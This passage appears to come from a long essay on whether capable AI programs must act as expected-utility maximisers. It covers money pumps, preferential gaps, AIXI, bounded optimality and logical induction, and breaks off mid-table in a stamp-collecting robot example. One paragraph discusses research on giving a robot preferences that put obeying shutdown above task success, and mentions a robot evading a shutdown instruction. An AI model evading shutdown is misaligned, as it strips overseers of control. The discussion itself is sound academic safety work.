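This differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot receives an extra dollar. The owner of the album may be unable to choose between it and the egg, even with a dollar added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function represents it, because the album would need the same number as the egg and also the same number as the egg plus a dollar. An agent with a gap still has to pick something when it faces a choice, but an arbitrary pick doesn't turn the gap into indifference.

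A gap in a program's preferences appears to make a money pump possible. Suppose a program holds A+, and a trader offers B for it. The program doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it may accept. The trader then offers A for B, and it may accept again. If it accepts both offers, it has given up a dollar for nothing. But its preferences don't require either swap, and Thornley proposes a rule that blocks the second by forbidding the program to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The program turned down A+ when it took B, and A is worse than A+, so it keeps B.

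A program can refuse every option worse than one it has already turned down without acting against its own preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it reasons backwards from the last choice. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and it prefers Y to Z. If the rule bans Y for being worse than X, it also bans Z, because Z is worse than Y and therefore worse than X. The rule therefore never bans Y while allowing Z. It also never bans both, because the program wouldn't have turned down X if every option that followed were worse. Under these assumptions, following the rule makes the program immune to every money pump for completeness.

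Real programs rarely know every offer they will get. Suppose the program turns down A+ for the album, a thief steals the album, and an insurer unexpectedly offers a choice between the egg and a cracked egg. Both are worse than A+, so the rule bans both. Thornley would blame a loss like this on missing information rather than on the preferences. A practical fix is to let the program take the best available option whenever the rule bans every option.

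Gustafsson objected to the rule on other grounds. After the first swap, A+ is gone, and the choice is between the album and the bare egg. The program's preferences give it no reason at that point to refuse the egg. His book defends the principle that rational choices don't depend on parts of the decision that an agent can no longer reach. Thornley answered that he is concerned with what advanced programs will do. A program could easily follow the rule, and it has a motive to, whether or not philosophers conclude that doing so is rational.

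Thornley has the stronger argument about prediction, since a programmer could implement the rule in a few lines. In practice, though, the rule requires the program to keep a record of what it has turned down. If someone restarts it without that record while it holds the album, it may accept the bare egg, which completes the money pump.

One commenter pointed out that closing the gaps might take a hundred times as much thinking, and that closing them arbitrarily could make matters worse. If the program decides on one occasion that B is better than A+, and on another that A is better than B, its preferences run in a circle, and the trader can exploit it again with the three swaps.

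### Would a capable program bother?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at a wide range of cognitive tasks). He suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict behaviour, though he doesn't argue for this. His objection to premise 1 is about continuity, for which nobody has produced a money pump that guarantees a loss.

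A program that puts avoiding a crash above any number of points will give up a point to remove a 10% risk of a crash, and the same point to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The second trade seems absurd, but the program gets something it values in return. It is also unclear whether anyone could easily exploit such preferences. If a stranger promises infinite value in return for £100, an AI that cares about infinite value should consider whether the stranger is lying and whether it could spend the £100 better elsewhere.

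Premise 2 has some support. Developers, market selection and AI systems themselves will all put strong pressure on programs to be competent, and avoidable losses look like incompetence. Bales replies that this pressure will favour the changes that bring the most benefit, and that immunity to money pumps may bring little. Companies, for example, face ruthless competition, yet many have boards that decide by majority vote. If Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X to Y, then majorities favour X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The board's preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent, and companies evidently survive this.

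Inconsistent preferences do a program no harm until someone exploits them. To do so, an adversary has to know the program's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. Such an adversary could often use deception, threats or better information instead, which consistent preferences would not prevent. The effort spent on consistency could also have gone into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market. Bales also notes that deciding exactly as expected utility requires can take an impossible amount of computation.

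The most interesting drawback he describes arises when a program trains its own successor. Suppose a program with circular preferences over A, B and C is to build a consistent successor. It has to give up one of its preferences, so although it prefers A to C, it might build a successor that prefers C to A. The successor will then pay to swap A for C, which is a change for the worse by the original program's standards. Omohundro's account of a program removing its irrationalities assumes that the program will prefer the result, and in this case it has a reason not to.

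Bales has no measurements, so he claims only that the drawbacks plausibly outweigh the benefits. He replaces the original premise with a weaker one, that development pushes AI towards resembling agents that no one can pump, most strongly in situations that it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk. We might therefore expect a trading program to have consistent preferences about prices, but not necessarily about things that never come up in its trades.

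Bales adds that the conclusion must be informative. If an outcome can include the time at which it happens, some utility function fits even the victim of the three swaps, since it may have wanted each item at the moment it got it. To predict anything, we have to restrict which utility functions we consider, and Bales thinks this requires knowledge of the AI, perhaps from studying how developers train current systems.

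### A force of unknown strength

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that every behaviour fits some utility function, but she thinks critics of coherence arguments conclude too much from this. Even if consistency rules out no behaviour, it can make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. A program whose behaviour looks consistent to an observer may also have conflicting internal preferences, which give it a reason to change.

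One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally saves $1 a week by agreeing to evening-only access. It now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the one for $5. Suppose its code contains a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then the program is wasting money that it prefers to keep, and it has a reason to revise the weights, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence.

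Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agrees. So knowing what is inside two systems can help predict their behaviour, even when they have behaved identically so far.

Grace describes three ways the pressure could act: a program may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more consistent competitors may displace it. She expects the resulting preferences to resemble the original ones but conflict less. For example, a program that trades one red ball for anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones will more likely settle on 12 than start preferring a particular sequence of red and blue. Because it then wastes less, it will pursue its aims more effectively, and in that sense become more goal-directed.

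We don't know how strong the pressure is. People still make inconsistent choices between gambles like those in Yudkowsky's switch example, though the pressure could have acted on humans for hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written primarily by Grace, lists conditions for a program to reform itself. The program must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The program must also treat the loss as a reason to change. If it approved of each of three swaps, it might instead conclude that paying 3 coins to get A back was a good deal. Experimenters can measure a language model's inconsistencies even if the model meets none of these conditions.

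In the comments under Grace's post, Shah said he had been disputing an earlier step, from "this program is very intelligent" to "this program cares about something". Grace then distinguished between weakly having goals, which means having some drive towards an outcome at least some of the time, and strongly having them, which means pursuing them consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence arguments can take a program from weak goals to strong ones, though he too did not know how strong the effect was. But the arguments can't give weak goals to a program that has none. His examples of intelligent programs that may lack even weak goals were expert systems, which apply stored specialist rules, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

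Richard Ngo's objection was more basic. He said that he didn't know what Grace's claim meant, and that nobody else did either, so he didn't call it false. His reason was that her argument needs preferences that exist separately from behaviour, but when she explains in a footnote what would count as one, she falls back on a tendency to produce certain outcomes. He compared expected utility maximisation to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points run out. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of too much damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

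Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem deriving health points from good triage would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points. His objection is weakest for programs like the gym assistant, where a programmer can point to the conflicting weights, and much stronger for trained networks, where no one has yet said which internal features would count as conflicting preferences.

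### Designers who want gaps

An AI's makers don't always want its preferences to satisfy the axioms. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that a safe AI must be able to handle violations of both completeness and continuity. They study a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which it has to learn from the human's choices. In their model, the robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational human, but it stays under the supervision of a less than fully rational one only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the human wants.

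Companies commonly train language models on data from people who compare two answers and have to say which is better. Someone who finds the answers incomparable will pick one arbitrarily, and may pick the other next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to the robot, so the guarantee for rational humans no longer applies. They propose letting the robot represent these gaps in the person's preferences. Unlike in Thornley's example, the gaps start in the human, but a robot whose only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences has no basis for filling them in.

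Their treatment of shutdown relies on giving up continuity. The designer ranks outcomes first by whether the robot obeys an instruction to shut down, and only then by how well it does its task, so no amount of success at the task can justify evading the instruction. These preferences have the same structure as those of the crash-averse program. The robot would give up some performance to remove even a one-in-a-billion chance of evading a shutdown, and here the designer wants it to. But if nearly every action changes that chance slightly, the task will hardly ever affect what the robot does, because task performance only breaks ties.

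### Behaving like a maximiser and containing one

If premises 1 and 2 were both true, they would establish only that capable programs are as-if maximisers. Yudkowsky makes this limit explicit in his example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Leaving aside options too large for the budget, Robert must behave as if he put a consistent price on a life, or he could move the money around and save more people. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with none in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. He may never think of a price, and may just rearrange the budget until he can't find a way to save more people. Bales also argues only about as-if maximisation, because he wants to predict behaviour.

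Omohundro goes further and expects a program to represent its utility function explicitly and guard it. Even if its makers left its goals buried in an algorithm, he argues, the program will realise that its future versions will also modify themselves, and that it should state its goals clearly if those changes are to serve them. Otherwise a program that loves books might come to burn them after a random change or a suggestion from an arsonist. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong critique of his paper, identifies this as a key assumption, since the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will have any drive to become a maximiser.

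Money pumps can't supply the missing step. The complete table of gambles gives the same answer as the explicit maximiser to every offer, so a trader who can't exploit one can't exploit the other. To conclude that capable programs will contain a maximiser, we would need at least these further premises:

- The program already has goals and represents them in some form, which Shah's objection warns us not to infer from its intelligence.
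- The program, or someone acting for it, can inspect and rewrite its code, and expects further rewriting later.
- A stored utility function preserves goals through rewriting better or more cheaply than the alternatives, such as testing whether each new version behaves like the old one.
- The rewritten program uses the stored function to choose its actions, since a function that nothing consults would not make it a maximiser.

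Omohundro's reasoning depends most on the third premise, which is doubtful. He allows that a program might delete parts of a utility function that takes up a lot of storage, if it predicts that it won't use them. An explicit function is easy to copy and check, but it is also easy to overwrite, like the single line in the gambling program, so an arsonist could change a program's goals more easily if they were written out clearly than if they were hard to find.

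## What "rational" can mean for a program with limited time and memory

The axioms and money pumps described so far leave out the time and memory that reasoning takes. A real program uses both for every calculation. Theorists have proposed several definitions of rationality that take this into account, most of which began as replies to an ideal that leaves it out.

### An agent with unlimited computation

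AIXI is the best-known mathematical description of a perfectly rational agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* how he built it from existing ideas. An agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment can use decision theory to choose its actions. If it doesn't know them, it can take the Bayesian approach and use a weighted mixture of candidates instead. Hutter's candidates are all the environments a computer program could generate, and simpler ones get more weight.

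AIXI acts in steps. At step k it performs an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. It chooses the action by this formula:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $q$ is a program, written as a string of 0s and 1s, and serves as a hypothesis about the environment. Its length in bits is $\ell(q)$ and its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.
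- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits only those programs that, given the actions, print exactly the observations and rewards in question. These include the past ones, which AIXI has actually received, and the future ones it is currently considering.
- $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward from now until step $m$, the last step of the agent's life.
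- Each $\sum$ over observations and rewards adds up everything the environment might send back at that step, and each $\max$ takes the best action at that step. They alternate because the agent will see each response before it acts again. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action itself instead of its score.

Suppose AIXI has one step remaining and only two programs reproduce the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one. It predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the longer one predicts 0 and 10. Going left scores 8 × 1 = 8 and going right scores 1 × 10 = 10, so AIXI goes right. An agent that used only the shortest program would go left.

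*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. For example, if going left is always rewarded, a program that can only go left beats any agent that has to learn this.

AIXI maximises a reward it receives from outside, which is narrower than maximising a utility function over outcomes. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy still exists. Both versions assume that the agent is separate from its environment, which is not true of any real program.

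### Why no computer can run it

The last sum in the formula runs over infinitely many programs, and some of them never finish. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the basic reason AIXI is incomputable, which is that there is no way to determine whether a given input to the universal machine will halt. A computer waiting for a 40-bit program to print its next observation cannot always tell whether the program is slow or stuck, so it may be unable to determine whether to include that program's weight in the sum.

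Some incomputable quantities can still be approximated. A function is limit computable if an algorithm can give a provisional answer at any moment and the answers eventually settle on the right one, even though nobody can tell when they have. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI is not limit computable by default, contrary to the earlier *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which claimed that a sequence of outputs converges to AIXI's exact choice. One problem is that if two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may overtake each other forever, so the provisional choice keeps changing. Another arises when the agent has no last step, because the usual definition of value then includes only futures in which the agent survives forever.

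Leike and Hutter fix both problems by changing the definition of value and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, which makes the agent limit computable. They also consider an agent that already knows the probabilities governing its environment. An ε-optimal policy for that agent is computable outright, so AIXI is incomputable mainly because of its enormous set of hypotheses.

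A computable version of AIXI could run every program up to a certain length for a limited time at each step, and use the best output. A limit of 100 bits would mean more than 10^30 programs per step. Much cruder approximations work on small problems. Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) treats AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. In Russell and Norvig's terms, AIXI is an agent function without an agent program. It can be a utility maximiser only on the Platonic reading, since no machine could contain the parts that its formula describes.

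### Knowing every consequence of one's beliefs

Perfect rationality requires an agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, which is hard even in a simple environment. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. It is required by the laws of probability, under which a logical truth must have probability 1 and any statement that follows logically from an agent's beliefs must be at least as probable as those beliefs.

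The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Leonard Savage's example of a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The definition of π already fixes the digit, so to comply fully with the theory the person would have to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Suppose a program wins 10 points for naming the digit but loses 50 for computing it. Computing the digit leaves it 40 points down, while treating all ten digits as equally likely and guessing wins it 1 point on average. Guessing is better, but the program's equal probabilities violate the laws of probability, which require a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine.

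Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, and suspected that trying would lead to paradox. The statistician I. J. Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but withholds it, so that one can be consistently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this changes the subject from a mathematical fact to a guessing game. Other theorists keep omniscience as the standard and measure how far a reasoner falls short of it. Such a measure could rank two programs, but it would give the guesser no credit for saving 50 points.

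### Russell's four definitions

Stuart Russell, co-author of the AI textbook, looked for a definition of rationality that a real program could meet. He and Subramanian compare four candidate definitions in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

**Perfect rationality** means acting at every instant to maximise expected utility, given the information received so far. Choosing an action takes computation, which takes time, so no perfectly rational agent exists outside trivial environments.

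**Calculative rationality** means eventually returning the choice that would have been rational when the deliberation began. Much early work in AI aimed at this. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game is calculatively rational, but it may take 10^50 times too long, so in a tournament it would run out of time before choosing a move.

**Metalevel rationality** takes into account the resources that deliberation uses. For each decision, the agent performs the best available combination of computations and action. A chess program of this type would choose which lines to examine as well as which move to play, and would stop when further examination was no longer worth the time. Good had proposed something similar under the name "type II rationality". But choosing the computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. To decide how long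 to spend on it, the agent would need another level of reasoning, then another above that, without end. Practical programs stop this regress with a fixed rule, such as a limit on how far ahead to look, but the rule is not guaranteed to be the best one.

**Bounded optimality** means being the best program that a given machine can run in given environments. In symbols, the best program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}), \qquad V(l,M,\mathbf{E})=\sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}} p(E)\,U(h_{l,M,E})$$

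Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments, each with a probability $p(E)$. The history $h_{l,M,E}$ is everything that happens in environment $E$ when program $l$ runs on $M$, and $U$ is the utility of that history. If a program computes for too long, the history includes its late action and anything that went wrong in the meantime.

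Some program can always meet this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian's example is chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 67,108,864 bits. The memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and because that number is finite, at least one of them must have the best expected results. The regress disappears too, because comparing the programs doesn't use any of their running time. If a program reasons about its own reasoning, the time it spends affects its results like any other computing time.

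The designer, however, still has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify it for chess, and they prove their results for much simpler agents, such as a machine that must sort each letter by postcode before the next one arrives. When there are many possible programs, finding the best one may be far harder than any decision that program will face.

Like Russell and Norvig's performance measure, $U$ belongs to the designer, so a bounded-optimal program can be one that scores nothing.

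### When the rule of thumb is the better program

Suppose a program must choose an action, and the action's value falls by 8 for every second the program spends computing. The program can use an exhaustive search, which computes the expected utility of every option and takes 10 seconds to find an action worth 100. Or it can use a rule of thumb, which computes no expected utilities and takes 1 second to find an action worth 70.

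| Program | Time in seconds | Value of the action found | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 1 | 70 | 70 − 8 = 62 |
| Exhaustive search | 10 | 100 | 100 − 80 = 20 |
| Rule of thumb, then search | 11 | 100 | 100 − 88 = 12 |
| Two seconds working out which to use, then rule of thumb | 3 | 70 | 70 − 24 = 46 |

The rule of thumb is the best of the four. Russell and Subramanian prove more generally that if each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program built from such procedures runs only the one with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time. The last program in the table always correctly determines which procedure to use, but it still does worse than a program that skips this step.

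On a machine ten times as fast, the ranking reverses. The search takes 1 second and nets 92, while the rule of thumb takes a tenth of a second and nets 69.2. The search would also win on the original machine if the penalty for delay were less than about 3.3 per second. So it makes no sense to call either program rational without specifying the machine and the penalty for delay.

Thinking about how to think can also help when situations vary. Suppose the rule of thumb finds an action worth 70 in half of all cases and a worthless one in the other half, so it nets 62 or −8, an average of 27. A 1-second test can tell the two kinds of case apart. A program that runs the test first, then uses the rule where it works and the search elsewhere, nets 54 in half the cases and 12 in the rest, an average of 33. The designer includes the test because it raises the average, and doesn't need another test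 to decide when to run it.

*Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) says that AI designers normally try to avoid explicit maximisation because they expect other ways of making the same choices to need less computation.

That expectation holds when time is scarce, but scarce memory can favour the explicit maximiser, which computes expected utilities. The maximiser needs only a few lines of code, while the complete table of gambles takes up about 129 kilobytes even at one bit per entry. On a machine with 10 kilobytes of memory, only the maximiser fits. On a machine with plenty of memory but little time, looking up the answer may be better.

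Which program is bounded optimal also depends on timing details that a designer may not know. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a program can use three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to find actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. It must act at a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second rule finishes in time in 30% of cases, so it is worth 0.21 on average. The 5-second rule is worth 0.25, and no sequence of the rules does better. With a different distribution of deadlines, a different program could be best.

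For this reason they also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, in sufficiently complex environments, its worst-case performance on a machine faster by some fixed factor is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine. They show how to build a single program that meets this standard for a family of deadlines and penalties for delay, by running a sequence of procedures, each with twice the time limit of the last. In the example with three rules, this program needs a machine four times as fast. A designer who doesn't know the deadline can therefore get the same worst-case guarantee by using a faster machine.

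### Simon's satisficing

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, had called for a standard of this general kind in 1955. He wanted to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour compatible with the information and computing power that organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the term "bounded rationality" to him, and notes that it now covers a wide range of theories about how people choose and how they should.

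Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, which means searching until an option reaches a preset aspiration level and then taking it. With an aspiration level of 60, a satisficer in the example above would accept the action worth 70 and stop. With a level of 90, it would keep searching and lose most of the value to delay, so its performance depends on how the level is set. Russell and Subramanian observe that researchers could calculate the best level for certain problems, but that this work left the rest of the agent's design fixed. Bounded optimality lets the designer change the whole program, including whether it has an aspiration level.

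### Computable standards for reasoners

Satisficing and bounded optimality don't specify how confident a program should be about the remote digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard for beliefs about mathematics that a computable reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays 1 if the statement is provable and nothing if it is refutable. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 0.3, anyone can buy or sell that statement's share for 0.3. A separate process keeps proving theorems, and the reasoner updates its prices every day.

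A Dutch book argument allows any set of bets, however hard it is to find. But a bettor who knew every theorem could always exploit a reasoner who didn't, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider only trading strategies that a computer can work out in polynomial time, which roughly means reasonably quickly. A reasoner meets their standard, and is called a logical inductor, if no such strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

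"Logical Induction" proves that a computable algorithm meets this standard. It also proves that any logical inductor's probabilities converge and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, a logical inductor learns to give them high probabilities early, even if their proofs take much longer to find. If no fast strategy can detect a pattern in a certain series of digits of π, the inductor's probability for each possible digit approaches 10%, the same probability that the sensible guesser gives in Savage's example.

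These guarantees hold only in the long run, and a reasoner that meets them can have arbitrarily bad beliefs before then. The algorithm in the paper is also far too slow to use. Logical induction shows that a reasoner can be sensibly uncertain about mathematics without logical omniscience, but it doesn't specify how good a particular program's beliefs should be by a given time. It is also a standard only for beliefs, so it doesn't cover how a program should act on them.

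*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, defines rational choice for an agent that faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers hypotheses, which are efficiently computable rules that recommend an option and predict its reward. Roughly, the agent is rational if its estimates are not too high on average in the long run, and if it keeps testing hypotheses that predict more reward than it expects, rejecting them only when the actual rewards fall short.

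Suppose that in every round an agent can take 2 points for sure or a ticket worth 10 points if some remote digit of π is a 7. Under one hypothesis, the ticket is the better choice and earns 3 points on average. The agent tries the ticket now and then, earns about 1 point per ticket, and so has grounds to ignore that estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents learn to value lotteries at their average reward, whether the lotteries are random or only look random to a fast program. The agent learns this by keeping a record of estimated and actual rewards, and does not need to assign a probability to any statement about π.

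The standard requires an agent to keep testing forever, which is harmless when a bad test loses only a few points. It does not protect an agent that could destroy itself with one test, and it does not constrain any single decision. A proof that a program meets the standard therefore gives a company no information about whether the program will choose sensibly the first time it controls a power station.

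### Consistency and responsiveness to reasons

The definitions so far evaluate programs by their results or their long-run record. Philosophers more often apply "rational" to a person's attitudes, such as beliefs, preferences and intentions, and they distinguish two senses. Structural rationality is consistency among a person's attitudes. Someone who intends to catch a train, believes that this requires leaving now, and doesn't intend to leave now is structurally irrational, whether or not that belief is true. Substantive rationality means responding to reasons, including evidence. Someone who believes that the moon is a hologram, and has adjusted all their other beliefs to match, may be consistent and still substantively irrational.

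Coherence, as the expected utility axioms define it, is a form of structural rationality, because the axioms constrain only how preferences fit together. Doyle describes two conceptions of rationality in AI, a logical one for judging thoughts and an economic one for judging choices. Both are mostly structural. Everyday judgments of rationality can also be substantive. Doyle notes that people call someone irrational for wanting to injure themselves, however consistently that person pursues the aim.

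Both senses seem to presuppose a subject with attitudes that it can revise. A trained language model has fixed weights once its developers release it, so it is unclear whether it qualifies. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton:

1. An agent believes something only if it is obliged to change that belief in response to strong evidence against it.
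2. An agent is obliged to do something only if it is able to.
3. A language model with frozen weights cannot change what it has learned.
4. So it has no beliefs.

If this is right, nobody can accuse the model of irrational beliefs, just as nobody can accuse an out-of-date map of stubbornness.

Goldstein and Levinstein reject the third premise because of in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to text it has just received. If a user asks for Marie Curie's nationality after giving Einstein's and Gandhi's as examples, the model often does better than it would without them. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which GPT-2, a language model from 2019, improved with additional examples much as a Bayesian would. The model doesn't keep what it has learned for the next conversation, but people also forget things.

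Their answer divides the model's representations into two kinds. Those stored in the weights are compared to dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when not thinking about them. Those in the network's activity during a conversation are compared to occurrent beliefs, which are currently in use. Only the second kind responds to evidence. On Helton's principles, the contents of the weights would then guide action and inference but be under no rational obligations.

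Suppose a model's weights encode that a certain bridge is open. A user writes that the bridge closed on Monday and asks for a route. If the model plans a detour, it has responded to a reason. If it sends the user over the bridge anyway, the running program can be criticised for not using information it had. In the next conversation, the model may recommend the bridge because it no longer has the user's message. Any blame then belongs to the developers, who could have retrained the model or given it a record of earlier conversations.

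Fixed weights therefore do not settle whether a program is substantively rational. AIXI's formula is also fixed, and so is the policy of any program, since a policy already includes a response to every possible history. AIXI learns only by responding differently as the history grows. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, too, the program stays the same while its internal state changes. Substantive rationality depends on whether the part that changes responds to evidence in the right way.

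It is less clear what "in the right way" requires. A table with a row for every possible conversation could also recommend the detour after the news about the bridge. If giving the right output for each input is enough, the table is as responsive to reasons as anything else. Many philosophers also require the agent to plan the detour because it recognises that the bridge is closed. On that view, an observer would have to know how the program produces its answer to judge whether it is substantively rational, which is the same kind of evidence the mechanistic reading needs.

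To judge structural rationality, we also have to know whose attitudes should be consistent. Language models can behave very differently after a small change in wording. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss one possible reply, that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, two conversations that contradict each other are no more irrational than two people who disagree. A contradiction within one conversation would still count against the agent in it, if that agent has beliefs at all. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. The answer depends partly on interpretationism, the view that to have these attitudes is to behave in ways that they best explain.

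### A chess engine and a theorem prover

Conventional chess engines have beaten the best human players for decades, so they are a useful test of whether capability requires any of these kinds of rationality. Such an engine searches a tree of possible moves, assigns a number to each position where the search stops, and assumes that its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine.

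A game-playing engine isn't perfectly or calculatively rational, because its search stops long before the end of most games. It has rules for how much time to spend on a move, but nobody has shown that they are the best. Nor has anyone shown that an engine is bounded optimal, and most engines clearly were not, since programmers keep finding ways to improve them on the same hardware.

The engine assumes perfect replies, so it doesn't maximise its expected score against its actual opponent either. Suppose two moves both lose against perfect play, but one sets a trap that most people would fall into. A program that maximised its expected score against people would set the trap. The engine rates the two moves equally, and still wins nearly all its games.

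A chess engine's evaluations need not be consistent. It may score a position as winning after searching ten moves ahead and as losing after searching twelve. If we call the scores beliefs, its beliefs often contradict one another, although it does revise them as it searches further. The engine also responds to a narrow range of reasons, since only the position on the board and the time on the clock affect its search.

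On the mechanistic reading, a chess engine that scores positions is a maximiser of a sort. Its programmers chose this design because it works well for chess, though none of the definitions of rationality required them to.

A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, has to make sound inferences, or its proofs are worthless. But Doyle points out that logic gives no guidance about which sound inference to make. From "it is raining", a prover can validly infer "it is raining and it is raining", then add a third copy, and so on indefinitely. A capable prover therefore needs a way to choose promising inferences, which is a matter of economic rather than logical rationality. A crude preference for short formulas may be enough, without any estimate of probabilities or utilities.

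Many theorem provers also violate consistency by design. To prove a statement, they add its negation to the axioms and search for a contradiction. They succeed only if the resulting set of sentences is inconsistent, as it is whenever the statement follows from the axioms. It is more natural not to count these stored sentences as beliefs, and to apply the demand for consistency to the axioms and the finished theorems. Otherwise, a prover would be structurally irrational whenever it succeeded.

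A program does not need logical omniscience either. A theorem prover that finds a difficult proof in an hour is useful even if it runs forever on other statements, and no program could settle every statement of arithmetic.

Both programs need a high value of $V$, which means good results on an external measure within the time and memory available. This is close to what "capable" means, so it tells us little about how they work inside. Both are also specialists, whereas Hutter defends a definition of intelligence as the ability to perform well in a wide range of environments. A program that met this definition could not rely on rules made for chess or logic. It might need general ways of predicting and comparing outcomes, but we can't tell from the definition whether those would include anything like a utility function. Russell and Subramanian expected that the details of optimal designs might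 be "rather arcane" and that learning would play a large part in finding them.

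## Whether a program can pursue anything outside its own memory

A chess engine scores positions that exist only in its memory. This causes no trouble, because the position in memory always matches the one on the board. A stamp-collecting robot's memory may not match the world. The robot uses readings from a few sensors to keep a count of the stamps in its inventory, and it bases all its actions on numbers in its memory. Some people conclude that it can't be maximising stamps, which lie outside its memory, and must be maximising its internal stamp counter instead. On that view, a machine with a utility function inside it could only have goals about its own memory.

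### The stamp and the counter

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, answers this question with a story about philosophers who meet a robot that always picks whatever leads to the most stamps. It ignores dice and bottle caps unless it expects to trade them for stamps. When the philosophers learn that a program with a few sensors runs the robot, they decide that it must be maximising the stamp counter in its memory.

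Soares first replies that the program has no more direct access to the counter than to the stamps. The counter is a pattern in a chip, the stamps are objects in a box, and the robot can change either one only by a physical process. He argues that the philosophers mistakenly imagine a little person inside the robot who controls the memory but not the inventory.

Saying that the program chooses more stamps because it chooses a higher counter explains one choice by another, like saying that a wall is red because it consists of tiny red atoms. A proper explanation describes steps that are not themselves choices. In Soares's version, the program uses sensor data to build a model of the world, including the number of stamps in the inventory. It predicts how many stamps the inventory would hold after each available action, then outputs the action with the highest predicted number.

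An engineer could build a different robot, one that predicts what number a certain memory location will hold after each action and outputs the action with the highest number. Soares considers this a more complicated hypothesis, but a testable one. Offer the robot a choice between one stamp and a direct increase in its counter:

| Offer | Predicted gain in stamps | Predicted rise in the counter |
|---|---|---|
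| One stamp | 1 | 1 |
| No stamp, and ten added to the counter | 0 | 10 |

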